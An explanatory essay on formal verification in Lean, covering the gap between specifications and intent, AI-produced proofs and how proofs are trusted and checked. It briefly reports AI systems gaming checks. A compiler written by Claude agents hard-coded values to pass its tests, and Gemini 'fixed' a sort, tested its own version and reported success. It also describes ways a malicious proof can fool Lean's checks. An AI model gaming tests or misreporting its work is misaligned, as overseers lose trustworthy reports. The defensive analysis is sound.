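# Formal specifications and the human judgment left over when machines verify AI output

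## What a proof assistant checks and what it takes as given

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Mathematicians use them to check long arguments. Engineers use them for formal verification, which means writing down what a program must do and then proving that it does so on every possible input. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the systems that have been formally verified.

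Formal verification has taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, covered 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and by Kleppmann's figures it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Language models now write programs in bulk and have become good at writing the proofs too, so verification is starting to need much less human labour, though people still have to decide what to prove.

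### From a wish to a verdict

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean), had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert zlib into Lean. Zlib is a C library for compressing data, and many other programs include it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, describes the result.

People who compress a file start with an *intent*, which is to get the same file back afterwards. They don't state this intent in a formal language, and most of them couldn't.

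The *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. The central one for zlib is that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing it must return the original. Whoever chooses the specification decides what "correct" means. The first version of the theorem also required the data to be smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes, about a gigabyte, a limit no zlib user had asked for. Claude, working without guidance, had chosen that bound because it was enough to finish the proof. In later slides, Lean (2026) restated the theorem so that the caller sets the size limit.

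Claude wrote the program and the proof as well. The *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, then checked the finished proof. In Lean, the kernel is a few thousand lines of code. It compares the proof only with the theorem, including the gigabyte clause, and has no access to the wish. It would also have accepted a valid proof if the theorem had set the limit at ten bytes. Whether to trust the kernel itself, or the compiler underneath the program, is a separate question. Both belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct but has no proof of its own.

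### Checking is mechanical, proving is not

A formal statement is a sentence in a language where every term has a fixed definition and the grammar allows only one reading. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" can be written in Lean roughly as "for every natural number p, if p is prime and 2 < p, then p is odd". Here "prime" and "odd" are names for library entries. Each entry has a definition that rests on further definitions, down to a few primitives, so the statement's meaning doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the words.

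A proof of that statement is a finite chain of steps, and the language has a short, fixed list of rules for what counts as a step. Checking a proof therefore takes no insight. The kernel compares each step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

Finding the chain is harder than checking it, because a prover has a huge number of legal moves at every point and most of them lead nowhere. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, held 283,067 theorems in July 2026, according to the course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. A proof usually needs only a handful of them, and a language model can guess which ones. The model can guess badly thousands of times, because the kernel rejects every failure with very little computation. The kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from.

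### What it takes to specify a sorting function

A specification for a program usually has two parts. The *precondition* lists what must hold before the program starts, and the *postcondition* lists what must hold when it finishes. The program has to meet the postcondition only if the caller meets the precondition. The size limit on zlib is a precondition. *Loop invariants* (2012) specifies sorting in this way. The caller must supply a non-empty array whose numbering starts at 1, and the program must leave an array that is in order and is a rearrangement of the original.

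Suppose someone writes only the part about order, for a function that takes lists of numbers:

`for every list xs: Sorted(sort(xs))`

Here `Sorted` means that no item is greater than the one after it. The empty list has no items, so it has no pair out of order, so it is sorted. A "sorting function" that throws its input away and returns the empty list every time therefore meets the specification, and the proof is about one line long. The kernel accepts it, and the kernel is right to. The fault lies in the specification, which is *too weak*: it accepts wrong behaviour. The repair is a further condition:

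`for every list xs: Sorted(sort(xs)) and Perm(sort(xs), xs)`

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. This condition alone would also be too weak, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together the conditions determine the answer, at least for plain numbers, because a finite list of numbers has exactly one rearrangement that is in order.

Even "rearrangement" has to be defined carefully. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) explains that two lists are rearrangements of each other when each contains whatever the other contains, but it limits this explanation to input without repeated elements. If this were the definition for all lists, a function that turned 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would pass, so a general definition has to count how often each item occurs.

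The course notes *Specifications in Practice* work through the example in Lean using insertion sort. The program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item where it belongs. On 3, 1, 2, it starts with 2 alone, which is already in order, then inserts 1 to get 1, 2 and inserts 3 to get 1, 2, 3. The proof uses two facts about insertion. Inserting an item into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and the result holds exactly the old items plus the new one. The proof then proceeds by induction. The empty list comes out as the empty list, which satisfies both conditions. If the method works on the rest of a list, these two facts guarantee that it also works after the first item is inserted, so it works on lists of every length.

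A proof checks a specification against every input, while tests check it against only finitely many, as Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization*.

The inserting step has its own precondition that the list is already in order, which the textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* records in a code comment. If a caller inserts 2 into the list 3, 1, the program compares 2 with 3, puts 2 at the front because it is no greater, and returns 2, 3, 1. The step still meets its specification, because the caller violated the precondition.

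The finished specification leaves out speed, among other things. *Insertion Sort* discusses the program's time and memory use but doesn't prove anything about them. Insertion sort takes time that grows with the square of the list's length, which is poor for long lists. A far worse program would also satisfy the specification, such as one that goes through all possible rearrangements until it finds one in order. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> rearrangements.

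The other gap is the order of tied items, which doesn't matter for plain numbers but can matter for records. Someone who has arranged emails by date and then sorts them by sender probably expects each sender's emails to stay in date order, but the specification "in order of sender, and a rearrangement of the input" permits any order among them. A sort that keeps tied items in their original order is *stable*. Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, the documentation for the merge sort in Lean's own library, has separate theorems for rearrangement, order and stability. The theorem that the output is a rearrangement of the input has no conditions, but the theorem that it is in order requires the comparison to be transitive (if a may precede b and b may precede c, then a may precede c) and total (of any two items, at least one may precede the other). The theorem about order therefore doesn't apply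 if the comparison follows the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

A specification can also be *too strict*, meaning that it rejects right behaviour. If someone had written "each item is less than the next" instead of "no greater than", no function could have met the specification, because the list 2, 2 can't be rearranged that way. Here the error would be noticed because the proof would fail. An overly weak specification is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier. The zlib theorem is weak in one respect. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

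### Valid, faithful, and right

When someone announces a proof that a program is correct, there are three things to ask, and they have different kinds of answer.

The kernel checks whether the proof is valid, but not whether the statement is *faithful*, meaning that it says what somebody intended, or whether the intent itself was right. The function that always returns the empty list has a valid proof, but the statement proved is not faithful. A hospital could specify a program that orders waiting patients by time of arrival, get exactly that program, with a proof, and then find out that it should have asked for order of urgency.

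Faithfulness is awkward to check because one end of the comparison isn't a formal object. Code has tests to run against. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, point out that nothing comparable connects an English sentence, which readers interpret under tacit conventions, to a formula with a fixed meaning. For Lahiri the only oracle for a specification is the user. *Insertion Sort* tells its students flatly that they cannot prove they have the right specification, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." (How far that holds up is a long argument of its own.)

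A specification can express an intent perfectly even when the intent is wrong. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* raises the question of who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, where a specification encodes values as well as logic. According to the paper, a formal, public specification doesn't resolve such disputes, but it lets people see and audit the choice.

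### Translating statements and translating proofs

*Autoformalization* is machine translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. Autoformalization of statements turns, for example, "the square root of 2 is irrational" into a Lean theorem without a proof. Autoformalization of proofs supplies the proof, either by translating a written argument or by searching for any proof that the kernel will accept. According to *SemantEq* (2026), large language models made translation from a few examples practical for statements in 2022 and for proofs in 2023.

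An error in translating a statement into formal language can go unnoticed. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a small example, a "theorem" named `primes_are_odd`, which states that for every natural number p, if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts the proof. Someone who read only the name would think a substantive result had been proved. A statement like this, well formed but not faithful to the intended meaning, is called a *misformalization*. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof formalized about a million competition problems by machine to make its own training material, too many for people to read every statement.

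A bad translation of a proof does not harm the final claim in this way, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, explain this with Proposition 6 of Book I of Euclid's *Elements*, which states that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes the sides are unequal, cuts the longer one down to the length of the shorter, and derives a contradiction. A Lean proof can instead flip the triangle over and match it with itself. This proof uses none of Euclid's reasoning, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the proposition holds.

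A formal proof needs to follow the written one when the question is whether the written argument works, as when a referee checks a submitted proof. A search that finds another route to the theorem will hide a gap in the original. Mao and colleagues built a system, Pistis, that ties the formal proof to the written one sentence by sentence. In the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, it found at least 52 gaps, two of them mistakes in the translated text, where a step cites the wrong proposition. But if the question is whether a theorem holds, or whether a program meets its specification, only the statement needs to be faithful.

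### What the verdict is worth

Much of the current interest in proof assistants comes from people who want a better way to supervise AI. Developers train language models partly on ratings from people or from other models, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a model can gain by looking right, and pages of confident argument easily persuade a reader. There is some evidence of this when the raters are models. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) discusses QEDBench, a benchmark built on more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading. It reports that model judges of university-level proofs were lenient and rewarded authoritative-looking typesetting over correctness, and that better prompts didn't fix these problems.

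The core of the case for verified output is that persuasive wording has no effect on a proof assistant's kernel. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by proof engineers, states the case fairly before criticising it: a signal simple enough to compute on a laptop would guard against sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) and other mistakes, and nobody would have to audit every output by hand. Kleppmann would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a proof, unlike a test suite, "cannot be gamed." Its example is a C compiler written by Claude agents, which contained hard-coded values that served to satisfy its test suite. The essay holds that a sufficiently adversarial system can do this to any fixed set of tests.

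The reply is that the judgment has moved into the specification, and most of the enthusiasts say so themselves. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones anybody cared about. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line but has a proof that runs to hundreds of pages and that few people could audit. Given a formal proof, a person has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

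Nobody in this argument thinks the kernel checks intent. They disagree about how much work is left for people and how hard it is. The optimists think little is left. Kleppmann calls writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* adds that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, insertion sort could be the specification for a faster sorting algorithm.

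Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy example, though, because its statement is short and concerns only whole numbers. A claim about a working system may be long, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out. If the program controls a nuclear reactor, a proof about the code alone may not give people the assurance they want. Each layer they add to the statement (the compiler, the chip, the temperatures in the reactor) makes it longer, until reading it is as much work as reviewing code. What gets verified may also differ from what people asked about. The same engineers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed insertion sort and asked for a test of it. Gemini corrected the sort, ran the test on its own version, and reported that the test had passed.

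That was a test, but a proof would not have helped, because a theorem about the rewritten function would have been true. The claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" applies only to the proof, not to the specification. A function that always returns the empty list can be proved to return sorted output. If the specification requires only that, the kernel will accept the proof, even though a human rater who looked at the output once would mark it wrong.

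## How AI has widened the range of work that can be checked

A proof assistant can check any argument that is written out in full, but for a long time most work went unchecked because writing it out was so laborious. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years of work, the proof's twelve referees were only 99% sure it was correct. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the matter. His project to formalize the proof ran from January 2003 to August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

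The *checkable frontier* is the boundary between work whose correctness a machine can check and work that people must judge. It took eleven years to bring the proof of the Kepler conjecture within what a machine could check. In 2026, the time needed for this kind of work fell sharply.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long and relies on a large literature, most of which nobody had formalized. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort to formalize the theorem in Lean since 2024. He has a five-year grant of £1 million and promised only to reduce the theorem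 to results known in the 1980s.

On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work on the whole theorem, and the agents finished on the night of 17 August. Anthropic published the proof in September. It has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and the final theorem depends on some 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents ran on a general-purpose internal model and produced about six billion tokens of output. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this output would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, but offers the figure only as an illustration because nobody outside Anthropic knows the real cost.

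The agents followed a simplified 1995 version of Wiles's argument. If Fermat's equation had a solution, its numbers could be used to build a particular cubic equation, the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a simpler modular form of a certain type must also exist. No form of that type exists, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

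Anthropic's first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a new set-up built on Prove2Me, a platform from Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where Peng works on Prove2Me, describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

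An agent takes an open statement and proves that it follows from a few simpler ones, which then become open statements that any agent can pick up. Lean can check each proof before the statements it relies on have been proved, so some agents can work on the final steps of the argument while others work on the earlier ones. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for what others have already proved. When the last open statement was proved, on the eleventh day, all the proofs that depended on it were complete within seconds, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

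People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. They also made occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", according to Anthropic. The agents built on human work, starting from Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other project. They also underestimated their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the deep results in the argument, but they proved the last part that evening.

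The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day by reasoning about one case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

Such errors waste effort, but they can't damage the result. Lean will not prove a false statement, and a true but oddly worded intermediate statement does no harm as long as the final theorem follows from it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that several of the famous theorems in the proof appear only in restricted versions. To trust the conclusion, a reader only needs to know that the last of the 29,500 statements is faithful, and Mathlib already had a version of that one. After the run, the team recompiled everything from source and used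 a comparison tool to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

Buzzard compiled the code himself and checked it for cheating. The Next Web reports that he asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, and he determined that they defined a convenience for writing proofs. He considers it extremely unlikely that the code used a hack to complete the proof.

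In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. He also wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", in a passage that a reader copied into a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026). He had already been 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the same passage, he says he still has to do what he promised his funders, which is to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic formalized the older proof, and Buzzard guesses that the company will feel its job is done.

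Few people will want to read the code. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with Buzzard's project, Claude listed many drawbacks. Roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files. Anthropic's documentation also warns against citing the restricted versions as formalizations of the general theorems. Buzzard, however, thinks machine-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. He points to the proof itself, in which later layers rest on earlier ones. That is good evidence that other agents can build on such formalizations, but Mathlib can't take the code as it stands, and its reviewers already have around 3,000 open contributions to deal with.

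### The Riemann hypothesis

By 2026 hardly any mathematician doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody needed Lean to believe it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was still open. It is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him saying that the argument, if printed, would be far too long for any human to check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself.

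The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to satisfy themselves that the proof was correct. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), declares "full confidence" in it. The statement goes through four questions: whether the theorem is stated correctly, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem and no other, and whether the proof is valid or was accepted only because of a fault in Lean. Buzzard had published these questions eight days before Alpöge's announcement, for use on any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean.

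Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. The question about faults in Lean concerns the trusted base, which needs a separate argument. The question about the statement was the easiest of the four, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The definition fits on one line, as Xataka notes, and Alpöge didn't write it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

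The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its $1 million prize for a proof until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. That seems reasonable for a prize, and people still have to work out what the proof's ideas are. But the experts best placed to judge whether the theorem is true accepted it within a day, based on a proof that none of them had read. This is the best single piece of evidence that AI has widened the range of work that can be checked.

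### Statements written before there was a proof

Someone who writes both the statement and the proof, whether a person or a model, can adjust the statement until the proof works, without meaning any harm. Claude did this with zlib when it added the gigabyte limit. A statement that was already in a library can't have been adjusted to fit the proof, because it was written first. It may still be wrong, but over the years other people use it, prove things about it and report unexpected behavior.

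In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Clay Institute problem. The proof passed in Lean, but mathematicians are still debating whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

Some libraries now exist largely to hold formal statements. Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind maintains, collects formal versions of open problems. Many come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician known for posing many problems. *Formalization of Erdős problems* explains that the collection doesn't generally include solutions. When someone later claims to have solved one of the problems, the formal statement to check the solution against will already exist.

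Where there is no such target, people who didn't make the discovery can write one. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude's help. Lean versions appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample independently in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their formal statement gives weaker protection than an entry in an old library, since they wrote it after seeing the map. Still, the claim is short enough for any specialist to read, and they were working separately in another proof assistant, with no reason to favor the discovery.

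### Open problems with a budget

Company announcements are a poor guide to how often this works. Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians to use Lean, has complained that companies report their successes but leave out the failures, the costs and the amount of human help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tries to provide this missing information.

In an earlier attempt, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for formal proofs, on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and it resolved nine. Those nine belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the problem on one reading and proved it on another,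 while a third reading remains open.

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted problems that people care about. Bloom runs the main website on Erdős's problems, and from the 652 open ones he picked those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 formal conjectures. For each one, a model has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean without human help, spending at most $300 and working for at most 72 hours.

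Lean makes a test like this possible. Earlier benchmarks of open problems mostly asked for a concrete object, such as a graph or a formula, that a purpose-built program could test, but most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. These programs also go wrong, which forced the organizers of one such benchmark to drop two problems in July 2026. The alternative is to have people check the answers. The First Proof project had thirty expert referees read 39 submissions, and it would need to find referees again for every new system.

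Adamczewski and Bloom tried five models, and four resolved no conjectures. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resolved two, for $218 and $247. OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for the model, so the test used an older model's prices. Attempts that ran to the budget limit actually cost $545 to $572, which makes the failures more informative than the budget suggests.

With a larger budget and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. One was the oldest of Erdős's open problems, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different totals. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be, and conjectured that for a set of n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of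 2ⁿ. Astra's counterexample shows that it can fall below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ, however small.

Repeated attempts on the same conjectures suggest that luck explains only part of Astra's record. Astra succeeded in all six attempts on one conjecture and all four on another, and failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. On the remaining conjectures it succeeded in only some attempts, so more attempts would probably produce a few more successes.

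In the main run, each attempt cost $300 and 3% succeeded, so a solution cost roughly $10,000 on average, counting failures. Across all attempts, the average was over $44,000 per solution. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, reports that OpenAI's announcement of 1 August stated a computing cost of about $2,000 for ten results, each with a Lean certificate. That is far less, but OpenAI chose which results to announce, while Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom's figures are therefore the better guide to what someone with a hard problem should expect to pay.

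### Programs with a specification supplied

In software, the comparable task is to write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. Researchers call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what the model writes.

The vericoding benchmark of 2025 has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The comparison is rough, because the languages don't share all their problems. Dafny and Verus also pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model must write more of the proof itself. On VERINA, a smaller Lean benchmark from the same year, the best general-purpose model proved fewer than 5% of the 189 tasks on a single attempt.

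These scores come from models at least about a year older than the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, so they are probably a lower bound on what current models can do. But the tasks are small, and a high score on single functions doesn't show that a model could verify a large system.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for extending verification largely on grounds of cost. He told Superinteressante that when he was at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. Models now do much of the work that made proofs so expensive, as they did in the zlib conversion.

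The older seL4 project averaged about 435 lines of verified code per person per year, with about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. In eleven days, the Fermat agents produced 65 times as many lines of proof as that entire project. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Isabelle specialists wrote the seL4 proofs, while a model generated the Fermat proofs in bulk and with a great deal of repetition. Even if the Fermat total is cut heavily to allow for this, the amount of proof needed no longer looks like the obstacle.

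In one respect, however, the comparison with mathematics makes software look easier to verify than it is. The Fermat agents started from a one-line goal that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries. Most programs have no such agreed goal, and no library holds a vetted statement of what a payroll system should do. Sometimes an older program can serve as the specification. Otherwise somebody has to write one, and the success rates above cover only the work done after that.

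### What still cannot get in

Some questions can't be checked yet because nobody has defined their terms in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore restricted themselves to problems they could state with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Formal Conjectures had no statement for 17 problems, so a model translated those into Lean, and Bloom read each translation to make sure it was faithful.

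Gaps in Mathlib also make proofs harder. A model may find a correct argument that uses a standard theorem missing from Mathlib. It then has to prove that theorem too, which can take more work than the argument itself. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had to formalize several areas of modern number theory before they could use them.

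These gaps are filling quickly. AxiomMath, a start-up, announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work centred on algebraic geometry. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that they turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. If outsiders confirm the company's claim and the definitions are faithful to the original, researchers in that field will be able to state and check new work without first formalizing its foundations.

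Other work is too expensive to check. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Smaller results need much less. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. A mathematician with a new theorem of moderate size can probably afford to have it checked, but checking a long argument that draws on an unformalized field could still be expensive.

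Other questions have to be reworded before the test can include them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Since a model in this test can only prove or disprove a statement, Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. They also had to leave out proofs that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one. Mathematicians value these proofs, and often nothing more useful can be said about the conjecture, but they neither prove nor disprove it.

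Making proofs easier to produce does not help answer questions that have no formal statement. First Proof's referees weighed novelty and the quality of the writing as well as correctness, and a paper's novelty cannot be stated as a theorem. The mathematician Daniel Litt writes that in his own research, finding the right statements to prove is often much harder than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom used the same kind of judgment to build their test. Lean could check whether a model had resolved one of the 68 conjectures, but Bloom had to choose which problems were worth resolving, a choice the paper calls "a very personal and subjective judgement".

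## What must be trusted for an accepted proof to count

Experts who accepted a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to trust both the formal statement and the program that checked the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what a statement means and whether its proof is valid as separate questions, and nearly all the tools it recommends are for catching invalid proofs.

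### What the kernel does

In Lean, every expression has a type; the number 5, for instance, has the type "natural number". A proof is also an expression, and its type is the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel works out the type of the finished expression and compares it with the statement to be proved. If someone applies the function to a proof of C instead of A, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

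People rarely write these expressions by hand. They write short commands called tactics, and Lean runs programs that search for a suitable expression. Those programs are large and have bugs, but as *What is the kernel?* explains, a reader can ignore those bugs because the kernel checks the resulting expression.

The kernel also keeps a record of what it has accepted, and new proofs can cite anything in the record. This includes axioms, which the kernel takes without proof. Lean has seven standard axioms, of which ordinary mathematics uses three:

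- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets people treat related objects as one object, for example when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any collection that isn't empty, even when nobody can say which member. In the words of Lean's textbook, it "magically produces 'data' from a proposition".

Authors can declare their own axioms. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. The kernel would accept the theorem because it follows from the axioms in the file.

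### Ticks in the author's own file

When someone completes a theorem in Lean's usual editor, two blue ticks appear beside it. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in that file and the files it imports. This is enough for people working honestly on their own theorems, but someone else who receives the file needs more assurance.

The ticks appear even if an earlier lemma has only the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so a reader can detect it by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. The list also shows any axioms the author added and whether the proof relies on the unchecked result of compiled code. Using compiled code is fast, but it adds Lean's compiler to what must be trusted.

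A dishonest author can get around this, because a Lean file can change how Lean reads it. Mathematicians use this freedom to add specialist notation and automation. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post by two formal methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, explains that a file can even redefine the syntax for stating theorems, so that the text on the screen no longer matches what Lean has recorded. Code in the file can also run while Lean compiles it, and might alter the reader's copy of Lean. A fault outside Lean's kernel can also make a bad proof look accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of one such case, with blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof.

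A tool called lean4checker catches some of these tricks. It uses the kernel to recheck the proofs that Lean stored when compiling the project. But it relies on the format of the stored files, which a skilled attacker could corrupt.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Most of them aren't misleading, but a reader can't tell from the ticks that mark accepted proofs which ones are. For malicious proofs, it recommends a stricter tool, Comparator.

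### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO developed *Comparator* to judge language models' proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. It tests whether a submission proves a statement that someone other than the submitter has set.

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a stranger sends her five million lines of Lean.

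1. She writes a short file, the *challenge*, which states the conjecture using Mathlib's definitions and has `sorry` where the proof should be. The stranger's file has to state the same theorem under the same name and prove it.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, where code can read the computer's files but can write to very few places. The stranger's code therefore can't tamper with the verdict.
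3. Comparator exports both results as plain data listing the definitions, theorems and proofs. None of the stranger's code runs after this.
4. It checks that the two statements are identical, and so is every definition they depend on, including definitions used inside other definitions. If the stranger had redefined "prime" to mean any positive whole number, the conjecture would be trivial, since 6 = 2 + 4 would count. The theorem would look the same on the page, but Comparator would reject it.
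5. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects the submission if any of them is missing from the mathematician's list, which normally has only the three above.
6. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel from the beginning. The mathematician can also have it use nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Adamczewski and Bloom put every submission to their Erdős test through this procedure, in a container separate from the one where the model worked.

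Comparator gives weaker protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to supply. A challenge might ask the solver to define an answer, true or false, and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. Comparator's documentation shows that a solver could cheat by defining the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis". The proof is then trivial, because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this proof, so the documentation requires a further check of every definition the solver supplies, possibly by a person.

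### What remains on trust

If the stranger's proof passes, the mathematician no longer has to trust the stranger. She still relies on Comparator's code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. At least one of the checkers she used must also have no fault that would make it wrongly accept this proof. And she must not have compiled the stranger's file outside the sandbox beforehand, because doing so could have altered her challenge.

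She also relies on Lean's logic being sound. Thomas, who reviews code for Mathlib but says he is no expert in type theory, wishes Lean had a full mathematical specification of its logic. He thinks the logic is currently defined by whatever the kernel accepts. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which would remove the need for some of this trust.

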